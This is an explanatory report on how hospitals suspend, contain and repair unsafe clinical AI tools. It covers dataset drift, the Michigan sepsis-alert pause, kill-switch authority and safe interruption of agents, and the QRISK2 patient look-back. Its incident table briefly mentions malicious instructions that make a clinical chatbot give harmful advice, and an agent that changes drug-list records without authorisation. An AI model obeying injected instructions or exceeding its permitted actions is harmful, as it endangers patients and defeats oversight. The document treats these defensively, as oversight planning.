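# Shutting down and repairing clinical AI systems found to be unsafe

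## What it means to switch off a clinical AI tool

A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning or a language model to produce output that affects patient care. Hospitals use such tools to mark suspicious areas on scans, warn nurses that a patient is deteriorating, draft consultation notes and, in a few cases, set drug doses. A tool that worked well when a hospital installed it can later become unsafe because the software or the hospital around it changes. Somebody then has to decide whether to stop using it, what stopping will involve, and how patients will get their care in the meantime.

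Suppose a hospital group uses an AI tool to flag possible lung cancer on chest X-rays, and the group confirms five such cancers a week. The tool normally flags 80% of them, or four a week. Then engineers update the software on the X-ray scanners, the images change slightly, and the tool flags only 65%, or 3.25 a week. It now flags three fewer cancers every four weeks. Nobody has changed the AI model, and it still returns an answer for every image. A radiologist makes the decision about each patient and may still find a cancer the tool doesn't flag, but the radiologist now has worse help and no obvious sign of it.

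### Tools that advise and devices that decide

The X-ray tool is decision support, meaning it advises a clinician, who makes the decision. A decision-making device produces output that takes effect before any clinician has judged it. One example is the automated insulin controller that some people with diabetes use, whose individual doses no doctor or nurse approves. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines such a controller as a device that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and other inputs and commands a connected pump to deliver them.

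In practice the boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. People tend to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems, which researchers call automation bias. It leads clinicians to follow bad advice and to do nothing when no prompt appears. The main worry with the X-ray tool is the missing prompt, since a radiologist with a long list may look less carefully at an unflagged image. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, compares the change in clinicians' work to the spread of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when pilots went from flying the aircraft to supervising it. Pilots then missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skill. The loss of skill matters particularly for shutdown, because a hospital that switches a tool off needs staff who can do the work without it.

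Under a US act of 2016, decision support software is exempt from the definition of a medical device only if it passes four tests, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a test or sensor. It must work with ordinary medical information, offer recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently check the basis for them. The X-ray tool analyses an image, so it is a medical device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device, because it gives a specific warning that leaves little time for checking. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's own findings, but it does intend to oversee the same software if it also analyses the image.

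The 2016 act also excludes software for hospital administration and for electronic patient records. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) notes that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some outside any federal regulation. Such tools can still hurt people. For example, a drafted note that lists a drug the patient never took may mislead the next prescriber. A tool's category can also change in use, which *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls "category drift". Software for appointment triage, for instance, becomes medical once its intended use shifts towards diagnosis or clinical risk.

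### How a tool becomes unsafe

Some failures are ordinary software faults that any program can have. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 113 recalls of 40 AI devices and attributes 85 of the recalls to software issues. Examples include wrong drug doses and scans that disappeared or went to several patients.

Drift is more specific to machine learning. A model learns patterns from one body of data, and its accuracy can fall when patients, equipment or clinicians' habits no longer resemble that data. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) collected examples in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. One model for predicting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the image. A more sensitive blood test for heart damage changed what a detectable result meant. A routine update to the electronic record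 can also unintentionally redefine a variable that a model uses. The scanner update in the X-ray example is another case of drift.

Drift is possible but not certain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields, but cautions that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. Degradation may also affect only a small subgroup of patients, and *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, warns of the danger when hospitals fail to notice it.

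A tool can also be biased against a subgroup from the start. Joyce and colleagues describe sepsis and risk models that learned from skewed historical data and may underestimate risk in non-white patients, who then get fewer alerts and are treated later. The tool's average accuracy can look acceptable throughout.

A vendor's update can change a tool's behaviour without the hospital knowing. Joyce and colleagues say frequent updates are one reason hospitals struggle to track safety events, and they want hospitals to require vendors to point out any version change that may affect patients. Language models can also invent text, known as "hallucination", in the same authoritative tone as accurate text. Tampering is another risk. When the FDA cleared an automated insulin controller, it warned that someone could exploit security flaws and cause incorrect insulin delivery, MobiHealthNews reported.

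Finally, people can misuse a sound tool. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Safety reports mentioned problems of use for 12 of the recalled devices, problems with the running of the software for 11, and wrong or unexpected output for 10. Ren and colleagues conclude that problems of use most often triggered recalls. The evidence for this is weak, because the counts differ by only one or two devices and a reported problem may not have caused the recall. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* classifies 182 recall events differently and attributes 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors. Recall counts are therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but not of which is most common.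 They also leave out every tool that the law does not treat as a device.

### The meanings of "off"

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital stopped the alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic records. Covid-19 had arrived a few weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the hospital had "deactivated" the model and that its AI committee chose to "decommission" its use. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the university "paused" the alerts. Karandeep Singh of Michigan is an author of both papers, so the different wording is unlikely to reflect different information. People in the field use these words loosely, although they describe different acts. A pause leaves the model in place, where it may still calculate scores that nobody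 sees, while decommissioning retires it permanently.

The Michigan case also shows that a hospital may have reason to switch a tool off before anyone has proved it inaccurate. Across the 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. They did not test whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may well have been accurate and still have been too many for the nurses to use. According to Scientific American, Epic has since released a second version that it says performs better.

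| Meaning of "off" | What happens | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the output | The model runs, but clinicians do not see its results | Staff compare the hidden flags with later diagnoses |
| Restricting use | The tool stays on for some patients or equipment only | Flags appear only for scanners without the update |
| Rollback | The tool returns to an earlier, validated version | No benefit, because the model never changed |
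| Suspension | The hospital removes the tool temporarily and investigates | No flags until staff find the cause |
| Decommissioning | The hospital retires the tool permanently | The group removes the tool and archives its records |
| Recall | The manufacturer removes or corrects a marketed device that is defective or breaks the law | The manufacturer sends out a version adjusted to the new images |

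Hiding the output is the least familiar of these. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently before a hospital first relies on it, and the same arrangement lets staff study a faulty tool without exposing patients to its advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for a rollback plan with every update, but rollback fixes only the faults that an update to the tool introduced. In the X-ray example, the group would have to reverse the scanner's update instead. A software recall often takes the form of an update, so a hospital may go on using a "recalled" tool with hardly an interruption. Under the *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, decommissioning includes moving the data, writing down the lessons and telling the people concerned, not just deleting the program.

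Hospitals can decide some of this in advance by setting a stop threshold, a level of measured performance or harm at which staff must suspend use. *High Time for Pathology AI* pairs this with a warning threshold that triggers an investigation.

### Failing closed and failing open

A failsafe is a feature or procedure that puts a system into a state safe for the patient when it fails. It is hard to know which state is safe. A tool fails closed if a problem stops its output, and fails open if the output continues. If the X-ray tool fails closed after the scanner update, the radiologists lose the 3.25 correct flags it still produces each week. If it fails open, they keep those flags, but clean results falsely reassure them about the cancers it now misses.

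Insulin pumps present the same difficulty with higher stakes. A person with type 1 diabetes can fall dangerously ill if they get no insulin, or if their pump keeps dosing from an outdated glucose reading, so designers avoid both extremes. In the trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the pump returns to a preprogrammed rate within 30 minutes of losing its glucose sensor, which limits the risk of too little insulin as well as too much. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* describes a similar feature in the Omnipod 5 pump. After more than 20 minutes without sensor readings, the system can enter a limited mode and deliver the lower of two background rates, one that the algorithm has adapted to the patient and one that the user has programmed. FDA rules for insulin controllers require manufacturers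 to document that safe therapy continues when communication between the connected devices breaks down. The controller must also keep a record of commands, malfunctions and lost connections.

While a clinical AI tool is off or degraded, clinicians and patients need a fallback, meaning another way to continue care. The fallback has to be maintained: during pregnancy, for example, patients on the Omnipod 5 still have to keep their programmed insulin rate current. The automatic mode does not use that rate, but the limited and manual modes depend on it. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals prepare a substitute workflow before a tool goes live.

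The insulin failsafes all respond to the loss of a signal, which the device can detect. The X-ray tool receives a complete image and returns an ordinary-looking score, so a failsafe of that design would never activate.

### Who can reach the switch

The manufacturer is whoever places a tool on the market (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act), and the deployer is the hospital or practice that uses it. Lee and colleagues think gaps in responsibility arise partly because control is spread across developers, vendors, institutions and regulators. Divided control also makes a tool harder to switch off, since each party can physically stop only some parts of the system.

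If a clinician disregards a result, the colleague on the next shift will still see it. A hospital's options depend on where the model runs. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital can stop sending images or keep the results out of its records. It cannot repair the model, and it can restore an earlier version only if the vendor offers one. If the model is built into the electronic record, hospital staff can usually turn off the alerts, as Michigan did, but the record company controls the code. Wong and colleagues hold that health systems are responsible for being able to assess and disable AI alerts quickly. Some AI, however, falls outside a hospital's usual oversight. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the AI committee of UW Health, in Wisconsin, which does not necessarily oversee AI within an FDA-approved device if the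 health system cannot modify the model and its performance is already well known. With such a product, the hospital may only be able to stop using that function or the whole device.

A manufacturer that runs the servers can withdraw a version from every customer at once. This is fast, but in the X-ray example it would also remove the flags from hospitals whose scanners never changed. A regulator has legal powers over the manufacturer but no connection to the tool. The FDA does not have those legal powers for software outside device law.

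There are three main views on how to ensure that unsafe clinical AI tools can be switched off. One is that the law should require an explicit failsafe in any device that makes or shapes clinical decisions. Another is that ordinary medical device law, with its duties to control risks and correct faulty products, is already enough. The third is that hospitals and clinicians should control the shutdown, because they are closest to patients and also use many tools that device law does not cover.

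## How an unsafe tool is taken out of use

All three views assume that someone can shut the tool down in an orderly way. Before launch, the hospital sets a warning threshold and a stop threshold, and names a person who may stop the tool at any hour. When the tool crosses the stop threshold, that person orders it shut off and staff switch to the fallback. Technicians save the model's version, settings and logs before anyone changes them. The hospital then tells its clinicians, the manufacturer and, where the law requires it, the regulator. It also makes a first estimate of which patients the tool affected and for how long.

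Real shutdowns can be much less orderly, as the University of Michigan's was.

### Michigan, April 2020

Michigan's sepsis model gave each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and triggered an alert at a score of 6. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, explained in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The committee stopped the alerts between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, when the level of alerts, in Singh's words, "felt untenable" to nurses.

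In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues attribute the alerts to the pandemic, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis because many feverish patients now had a virus. Wong and colleagues add that even an accurate alert might have started a treatment routine designed for bacterial infection. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts "spurious", but that is the committee's judgement, and no accuracy test supports it.

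The published accounts are clear about who decided to turn the alerts off and why, but they give few other details. They do not give the exact date, name the person who turned the alerts off, or mention any alert level agreed beforehand. They also do not describe how nurses watched for sepsis in the meantime, whether anyone rechecked patients, or when the alerts came back. The alerts probably came back, because Singh later said, in the present tense, "We use an alerting threshold of 6". Raising that threshold would have been a milder step in April 2020, since it would have silenced the lowest-scoring alerts and kept the rest. It is unclear from the accounts whether the committee considered this.

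The model apparently kept running after the pause, since the scores Wong and colleagues studied, which include Michigan's, continue to 25 April. In effect, the hospital only hid the output, so researchers could study the period later.

Muting is a more common half-measure, but it can make the tool less accurate. Many hospitals let staff silence a patient's alerts for a while after the first one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) modelled this practice for the second version of Epic's sepsis model. It measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. Muting lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm silences a later alert that would have mattered. The result comes from one regional health system that had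 not adjusted the model to its own patients, so other hospitals may do better.

### Thresholds fixed before launch

Judging roughly from Wong and colleagues' weekly figures, a preset threshold would have led to a pause in alerts about as quickly as Michigan's nurses did. In the eight weeks before the first Covid-19 case, 9% or 10% of inpatients across the 24 hospitals set off an alert each day. The share was 11% one week after the week of the first case, then rose to 15%, 21% and 23%. A hospital with a warning threshold of 12% and a stop threshold of 20% would have had its warning in the week of 15% and stopped its alerts in the week of 21%, which is about when Michigan paused its own. The warning would have given the hospital about a week's notice, enough to brief staff and arrange another way of watching for sepsis. This comparison is generous to the thresholds, because they were chosen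 with hindsight and applied to an average over many hospitals, and the smaller hospitals varied much more.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) sets out a far more detailed plan for shutdowns. The council is a US coalition of healthcare organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. Almost 500 hospitals, insurers, drug companies and technology firms belong to its cybersecurity group. The guide is voluntary. It is about cybersecurity and covers clinical safety only where the two overlap, which probably explains some of its gaps.

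The council wants hospitals to write "clear triggers for pulling an AI system from service" into their incident plans, but it leaves the numbers to them. Its template lists an accuracy drop of more than "X%" as a sign of model failure, and gives the example of a sepsis model whose sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.60. Out of 100 patients who develop sepsis, that model used to miss 15 and now misses 40. Few people would argue for keeping it in use, but smaller drops are harder to judge, and the template leaves hospitals to make those decisions without guidance. Leaving the percentage blank is defensible, since no single figure could suit both a scheduling tool and an insulin controller.

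In principle, a hospital should stop using a tool when patients would do better with the fallback. The council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), a companion document about vendors, similarly calls for suspending a tool if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of continuing. Hospitals rarely know how well their staff would do without the tool, so in practice they need a stop threshold based on something they can count.

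Staff can monitor the X-ray tool by the share of X-rays it flags, which they can count the same day. Sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, is the more obvious measure, but a confirmed diagnosis can take weeks, and the hospital group sees only five cancers a week. Suppose the group takes 2,000 chest X-rays a week and the tool normally flags 200 of them, or 10%, most of which turn out not to be cancer. The group could investigate if the share falls below 9% in any week, and stop the tool if it stays below 8% for two weeks running. Waiting for the second week prevents some false alarms but delays the shutdown by seven days. A falling share gives staff a reason to stop and investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tool has got worse, because the patients might simply be healthier.

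A serious injury, signs of tampering or an unannounced change of version could each justify an immediate stop without statistical evidence. Finlayson and colleagues also recommend that IT departments flag every institution-wide change to the systems that supply data to a model. In the X-ray example, this would have been by far the easiest safeguard. Staff could have run a few hundred old and new images through the tool before the scanner update went live.

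Each threshold also needs an action attached to it. The council's main guide requires a "formal review" when a tool drifts past its limits, but a review can take weeks while the tool stays in use. The guide is stricter about updates, where a material fall in any measure should halt the rollout. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that laboratories decide in advance how a tool should behave when it fails, and when it should decline to give an answer. Agreeing on all this before launch matters partly because, once a department relies on a tool, its staff have an interest in explaining away bad numbers.

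### Who may stop the tool

The Health Sector Coordinating Council assigns the "kill switch", the control that takes a tool offline, to security and IT staff. The chief information security officer is accountable for the decision if the incident concerns security, and the chief medical officer if it concerns clinical safety. But staff may not know at first which kind of incident it is, especially overnight. A sudden fall in the number of images the X-ray tool flags could come from an attacker, a corrupted image feed or a scanner update, and each officer may wait for the other to act. One of them needs to be the default, and the chief medical officer seems the better choice for a tool that affects diagnosis or treatment.

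Both posts are senior, and the guide contains no rota for nights or weekends. It also requires more than one person to approve "high-impact actions" made with the control that disables or pauses an AI system. This is reasonable because an attacker or a careless employee could hurt patients by turning off a sepsis alert. But a lone doctor on a night shift may have to find a colleague before stopping a tool that is giving dangerous advice. For decision support, it seems better to let one authorised person stop the tool but require two to restart it. For a decision-making device such as an insulin controller, where stopping can itself cause harm, a second opinion may be worth a few minutes' delay.

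Committees are too slow to be the only ones with authority to suspend a tool. The council recommends that AI committees meet monthly, with extra meetings for urgent matters. Michigan's committee could deal with an alert that had become a nuisance over several weeks, but it could not have acted quickly enough to stop a tool that suddenly began recommending tenfold overdoses. A hospital can let the senior clinician on duty suspend any clinical AI tool and have the committee review the decision afterwards.

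Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents, which is not specific to medicine, lists as a success factor having at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes. That is a reasonable target for the X-ray tool, but an hour could be too long for a tool that controls a drug.

### Triage and containment

The council sorts AI incidents into six categories, which matter for a shutdown because they call for different first moves.

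| Category | The council's example | Likely first move |
|---|---|---|
| Model failure | A sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.60 | Hide the output and keep the model running for study |
| Model compromise | Malicious instructions make a clinical chatbot give harmful advice | Cut the connections and replace the passwords and access keys |
| Data poisoning | A corrupted laboratory feed makes a diagnostic tool less accurate | Isolate the feed and check every other tool that uses it |
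| Privacy breach | A language model reproduces patients' identities from its training data | Stop the leak and check legal duties to notify |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | An agent that handles insurance approvals changes drug-list records | Halt the agent and trace what it has done |
| Supply chain compromise | A flaw in one underlying model affects four clinical tools | Consider stopping all four |

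The X-ray tool would count as a model failure, even though the fault began in the scanners.

During triage, staff then ask which patients and decisions the faulty output may have affected, and over what period, which the council calls the "blast radius". They also ask whether any patient needs urgent attention, whether the danger is continuing, and whether the law requires a report. The guide places triage before containment, but staff can't sensibly finish triage first because working out which patients were exposed may take days. A credible alarm is enough to justify pausing a tool that is still on.

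Containment has three stages. In the immediate stage, staff use the kill switch or the manual fallback to take the tool out of clinical work, preserve the model's state as evidence, and revoke its access if they suspect an attack. In the short term, they isolate the data feeds and connections involved, ask the vendor for help, and tell clinical leaders that the fallback is in force. The extended stage is a full investigation, including whether other tools share the faulty component. The council also says to "ensure containment does not impact clinical workflow or patient safety". Taken literally, this is impossible, because removing a tool that people use always changes their work. The companion guide's approach, which is to weigh harm against benefit, is more realistic.

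A hospital needs to know how to turn off an AI tool before an incident occurs. The council recommends that hospitals of every size ask vendors a set of essential questions, including whether the customer can safely disable or bypass the product. If technicians simply remove the X-ray tool's flags, every image will look like one the tool found normal. The hospital therefore has to warn radiologists before the flags disappear and keep a notice on the screen afterwards. Other software may also depend on the flags. If the hospital uses them to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, it needs another way to order the queue as soon as they are removed.

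The council requires the hospital to have a written fallback procedure for every AI tool in a critical workflow, test the fallback at least once a year, and train the staff who will use it. The hospital must also have enough people and equipment to run the fallback until the tool is due back.

The hospital preserves evidence after stopping the tool and before anyone repairs it. If the vendor installs a fix first, nobody may be able to rerun the old model on past images to see what it missed. The council wants hospitals to keep every version they have used, with its settings, and logs of the outputs and the clinicians' decisions. A hospital can do this for a model on its own computers, but when the vendor runs the model, the hospital holds only the outputs and has to ask the vendor to keep the rest. That is a good reason to put the duty in the contract. For the X-ray tool, staff also need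 the scanners' software versions, because the model's own files would show no change.

The vendor needs to know immediately after the clinicians, because it may be able to warn other hospitals. The council's main guide allows a vendor up to 72 hours to tell the hospital about a compromised or corrupted model where law or contract requires notice, during which the X-ray group would take about 860 more images. Its companion guide suggests between 2 and 24 hours, depending on severity. The council also asks each hospital to decide in advance which events require a report to the FDA and who will send it.

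### Leaving in stages

The council's plan begins by switching the tool off, whereas Lee and colleagues put that step near the end. Their "safe exit" starts only once monitoring and testing have shown a lasting risk that nobody can adequately reduce. The first stage is conditional suspension, which restricts the tool to defined settings, and the second is rollback. If the risk is still unacceptable, the hospital decommissions the tool or the manufacturer recalls it.

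In one scenario illustrating this approach, clinicians using a sepsis model in intensive care notice fewer alerts for high-risk patients, and monitoring shows that the scores no longer match the real risk in some groups. Staff confirm the problem by checking recent records, and the developer adjusts the model under a plan agreed in advance. Withdrawal of the tool begins only if the adjustment fails. The scenario doesn't include a pause in the meantime, so the tool presumably stays in use throughout, even though clinicians already have reason to fear late treatment.

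Lee and colleagues make a serious argument for rolling back slowly, because hospital record systems may depend on the tool in ways that make it hard to return quickly to an old version, and clinicians who have adapted to the new version may make mistakes when it suddenly changes. The council's companion guide also warns that rollback is harder for AI than for ordinary software and asks hospitals to retest the old version under current conditions.

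The two approaches suit different faults. The staged exit is a reasonable choice for slow drift in a tool that advises, because the output that remains may still be useful. The switch is needed for tampering or for a wrong dose from a decision-making device. Hospitals could also combine the two by starting with a quick, reversible hold and then choosing among Lee and colleagues' stages. Neither document gives evidence that its order of steps leads to less harm. Lee and colleagues wrote a viewpoint article with an invented scenario, and the council's reading list consists of standards, laws and other guidance.

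### Stopping an agent midway

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out in steps, using other software. It might search a patient's record, submit an order and send a message before any human looks at the result. The Health Sector Coordinating Council points out that a clinician can ignore a bad recommendation, but an agent may already have acted on it.

Even if an off switch works perfectly, stopping an agent partway through a task can leave a patient worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. For example, an agent moving a patient from one blood thinner to another might cancel the old drug, order the new one, inform the pharmacy and book a blood test. If someone switches it off after the first step, the patient has no blood thinner and may develop a clot. If the agent orders the new drug first and is switched off before cancelling the old one, the patient may get both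 drugs and bleed.

The council therefore requires that staff be able to switch an agent off, interrupt a sequence partway, stop actions already under way from completing where technically possible, and quarantine waiting actions until a human has reviewed them. Staff must also save the agent's state for the investigation. The hospital has to assign these tasks to named roles and test the procedure at least once a year. The council also requires human approval before an agent submits a clinical order or changes a patient's record, which should reduce the number of bad actions. Approval doesn't solve the blood thinner problem, because a doctor could approve both steps and the agent could still be interrupted between them.

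The guide has no procedure for orders that the agent leaves half-finished. A sensible procedure would start by listing, for each patient, what the agent has completed, what is in progress and what is waiting. A clinician would then decide whether to finish each task by hand or reverse it, starting with drugs and other treatments that are dangerous to interrupt. Designers can make this easier by linking steps that belong together, so that, for example, the cancellation of an old order takes effect only when the new order does. Some actions cannot be undone, such as giving a patient a dose or sending a message that the patient has already read. Staff need to know before an incident whether an agent's actions are reversible, how long a human takes to intervene and whether the intervention can halt an action that has already begun. The council's inventory of AI systems records this information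 for each agent.

Revoking an agent's access keys stops it quickly, but may interrupt it in the middle of a task. Unless staff suspect an attack, it is probably safer to pause the agent before revoking its access. Agents can also depend on each other. In the council's example, a triage agent's failure spreads to the agents that manage beds and staffing. Whoever stops the first agent has to stop the others too, or at least make sure they aren't using outdated information.

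All of this is expert opinion. The guide describes no real case in which a hospital halted a clinical agent midway.

### The X-ray tool's first 24 hours

Suppose the hospital group uses the thresholds described above and its monitoring software counts the week's flags every Friday evening. Engineers finished the scanner update two weeks ago. Last Friday, 7.5% of X-rays were flagged, which set off a warning that staff are still investigating. This Friday the figure is 7.5% again.

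| Time | Role | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 21:30 | On-call imaging IT specialist | Receives the stop alarm |
| 21:45 | On-call imaging IT specialist | Confirms the count, checks that all images reached the tool, and phones the duty radiologist |
| 22:00 | Duty radiologist | Orders the suspension, without waiting for a committee |
| 22:05 | Duty radiologist | Tells everyone reading X-rays that a missing flag no longer means anything |
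| 22:15 | On-call imaging IT specialist | Hides the flags, puts a notice on the viewing screens and blocks any change of version |
| 22:20 | Duty radiologist | Starts the fallback: unaided reading, in order of clinical urgency |
| 23:00 | On-call imaging IT specialist | Saves the settings, logs and scanner software versions |
| 23:30 | On-call imaging IT specialist | Reports the fault to the manufacturer and asks it to preserve the model |
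| Sat 08:00 | Chief medical officer | Leads triage with the security, privacy and patient safety officers |
| 10:00 | Scanner engineer | Matches the fall in flags to the date of the update |
| 13:00 | Patient safety officer | Lists the X-rays taken since the update |
| 16:00 | Compliance officer | Decides whether the law requires a report and records the reasons |
| 21:30 | Chief medical officer | Confirms that the tool stays off and names the person who will lead the repair |

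The tool is out of use 45 minutes after the alarm. Little of this timetable rests on direct evidence. Wong and colleagues' figures support monitoring the volume of output, which changed sharply when the patients did, and Michigan provides a precedent for hiding the output while the model runs. The early message to radiologists follows from research on automation bias. The rest comes from expert advice or common sense, including the two-week rule, the duty radiologist's authority, the order of the notices and the times. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise describes its own scheme as "not a formally validated standard".

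The first list of patients will be long, because the tool left 3,700 of the group's 4,000 chest X-rays unflagged over the two weeks. About ten of the 4,000 patients probably have lung cancer. The tool would have left two of those cancers unflagged at its usual sensitivity of 80%, and about 3.5 at the 65% caused by the fault, so the fault accounts for one or two. Radiologists may have found them anyway. On Saturday afternoon the patient safety officer knows the dates, the scanners and the 3,700 names, but nobody in the group can make this estimate yet because the 65% figure will emerge only as diagnoses come in.

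By Saturday evening the chief medical officer has to decide what to do next. If some of the group's scanners never received the update, the tool could be turned back on for those alone, which Lee and colleagues would call conditional suspension. The engineers could also reverse the update. But the update may have fixed something else, such as a security flaw or an error in the radiation dose, so the group has to check first with the scanner's manufacturer, which is unlikely to reply before Monday.

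## How patients are followed up and the tool is repaired or retired

Once the X-ray tool is off, the hospital group has to find and help the patients whose care may have suffered, and decide whether the tool can be repaired. The patients come first, because a missed cancer keeps growing while the engineers work. Under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's plan, clinical reviewers, quality staff and the patient safety officer establish which patients the fault affected, and the chief medical officer is accountable for their work, while data scientists, compliance staff and regulatory staff retest the tool.

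### Finding the patients

The search for affected patients, or look-back, begins with an exposure window, which runs from the first faulty output to the last one that clinicians saw. The end is easy to date because somebody turned the tool off, but the start is harder. If staff set the start too late, they will leave patients out, so it makes sense to begin with the earliest plausible date and narrow the window as evidence comes in. If engineers updated the X-ray scanners on different days, each scanner needs its own start date.

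Staff then work out the correct result for each patient in the window. If a corrected version of the tool exists, they can run the old cases through it. Otherwise clinicians have to re-read the cases, which is slower but doesn't depend on the repair. Staff rank the patients whose results change by how much a prompt call could still help them. Someone with a possible early cancer who is fit for surgery belongs at the top, while a patient who is tolerating an unnecessary drug well can usually wait a few weeks. The hospital contacts the patients in that order, corrects their records and explains the error.

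General practitioners (GPs) in England had to do most of this in 2016.

### The QRISK2 error

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs used it to help decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, a record system from the company TPP, filled in each patient's history automatically, but some of those histories were wrong. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported TPP's explanation that the calculator lacked some clinical codes and that further errors arose in translating between two coding systems. The formula itself was sound, and a GP who cleared the fields and typed in the history by hand got the right score. QRISK2 is a conventional statistical model, simpler than most clinical AI, but any tool that takes its data from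 patient records could develop the same fault.

The shutdown was slow. Pop-up messages had warned GPs for some months that scores might be inaccurate, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. On 29 April 2016 practices received lists of patients who might have missed out on statins or be taking them unnecessarily. The calculator stayed on for roughly two more weeks, until the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, directed TPP to disable it. A correct version of QRISK2 was available online the whole time, so it is hard to see a good reason for the delay. Pulse reported that the regulator would investigate the delay.

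Estimates of the problem's size also changed. The first lists covered scores since October 2015, but TPP later said that some of the faults dated from 2009. *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (Management in Practice, 2016) reported the regulator's mid-May estimate that the fault could have affected 35% of practices. By 10 June, TPP's estimate was 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. On 9 June, the MHRA (2016) confirmed that the calculator was working again and described the overall risk to patients as low.

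As NHS England's head of primary care commissioning, Geddes sent practices a letter, *In full*, explaining how to conduct the review. TPP's software recalculated scores with the repaired tool and sorted the patients who most needed attention into four groups.

| Priority | Patients | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not on statins; old score below 20%, and either a new score of 20% or more or a condition that calls for statins anyway | Untreated high risk |
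| 2 | Not on statins; score rose from below 10% to between 10% and 20% | Untreated moderate risk |
| 3 | On statins; score fell from 10% or more to below 10% | Possibly unnecessary treatment |
| 4 | High blood pressure but no drugs for it; score rose from below 20% to 20% or more | Untreated blood pressure |

The cut-offs come from national guidance, which recommended offering statins above a risk of 10% (20% until 2014) if lifestyle changes were not enough. GPs had to tell every patient with a "clinically significant" error what had gone wrong, how it had happened, what it meant for their care and what they could do about it. They could tell some patients at a routine visit, but had to contact others sooner. When patients had moved to a practice that used different software, the health service's information centre sent the new practice each patient's NHS number, old score and new score.

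An important limitation of the review was that the new scores used each patient's current data, so they reflected ageing and new illnesses as well as the correction. If a woman's score had risen from 9% in 2010 to 12% in 2016, ageing or new illness might have explained the whole increase. Current data were the right choice for deciding who needed treatment now, but finding out whom the fault had harmed would have required running the repaired formula on the records as they stood at the time. A patient who asks whether the error delayed their treatment, or who claims compensation, needs that calculation.

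Even old records might not have helped the third group. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so nobody could tell what a patient's score would have been without the drug. Geddes passed on advice from two national clinical directors to admit the uncertainty to the patient, who could then stay on statins or try stopping, with a new score every year.

TPP said that GPs could do most of the reviews at their desks, and that the error had pushed only a "handful" of patients across a treatment threshold. Although the average change in score was small, even a small error can harm patients near the threshold, because it can decide whether they get a drug. Even two patients pushed across it per practice would total 5,200 people.

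### An X-ray look-back in numbers

Suppose a second hospital group uses the same X-ray tool and has installed the same scanner update. The numbers here are invented. This group takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week and runs a chest clinic, so it too confirms about five lung cancers a week. It relies on confirmed diagnoses and doesn't count the tool's flags, so it discovers the fault only after 14 weeks. By then it has X-rayed 14,000 patients, once each.

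The manufacturer supplies a corrected version, and staff run all 14,000 films through it. It flags 420 that the faulty version did not. A radiologist reads those 420 and finds 60 suspicious. Of these 60 patients, 20 are already in follow-up because another doctor noticed something or the patient came back with symptoms. The group contacts the other 40 and offers them a CT scan, a more detailed X-ray.

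The group can check whether these figures are plausible. About 70 of the 14,000 patients have lung cancer. The tool would have missed 14 of them at its usual sensitivity of 80%, and 24 or 25 at 65%, so the fault accounts for ten or eleven of the missed cases. Some of those will be among the 20 patients already in follow-up. So at least three-quarters of the 40 people who get a phone call probably do not have cancer, and the caller should tell them that most people in their position are well.

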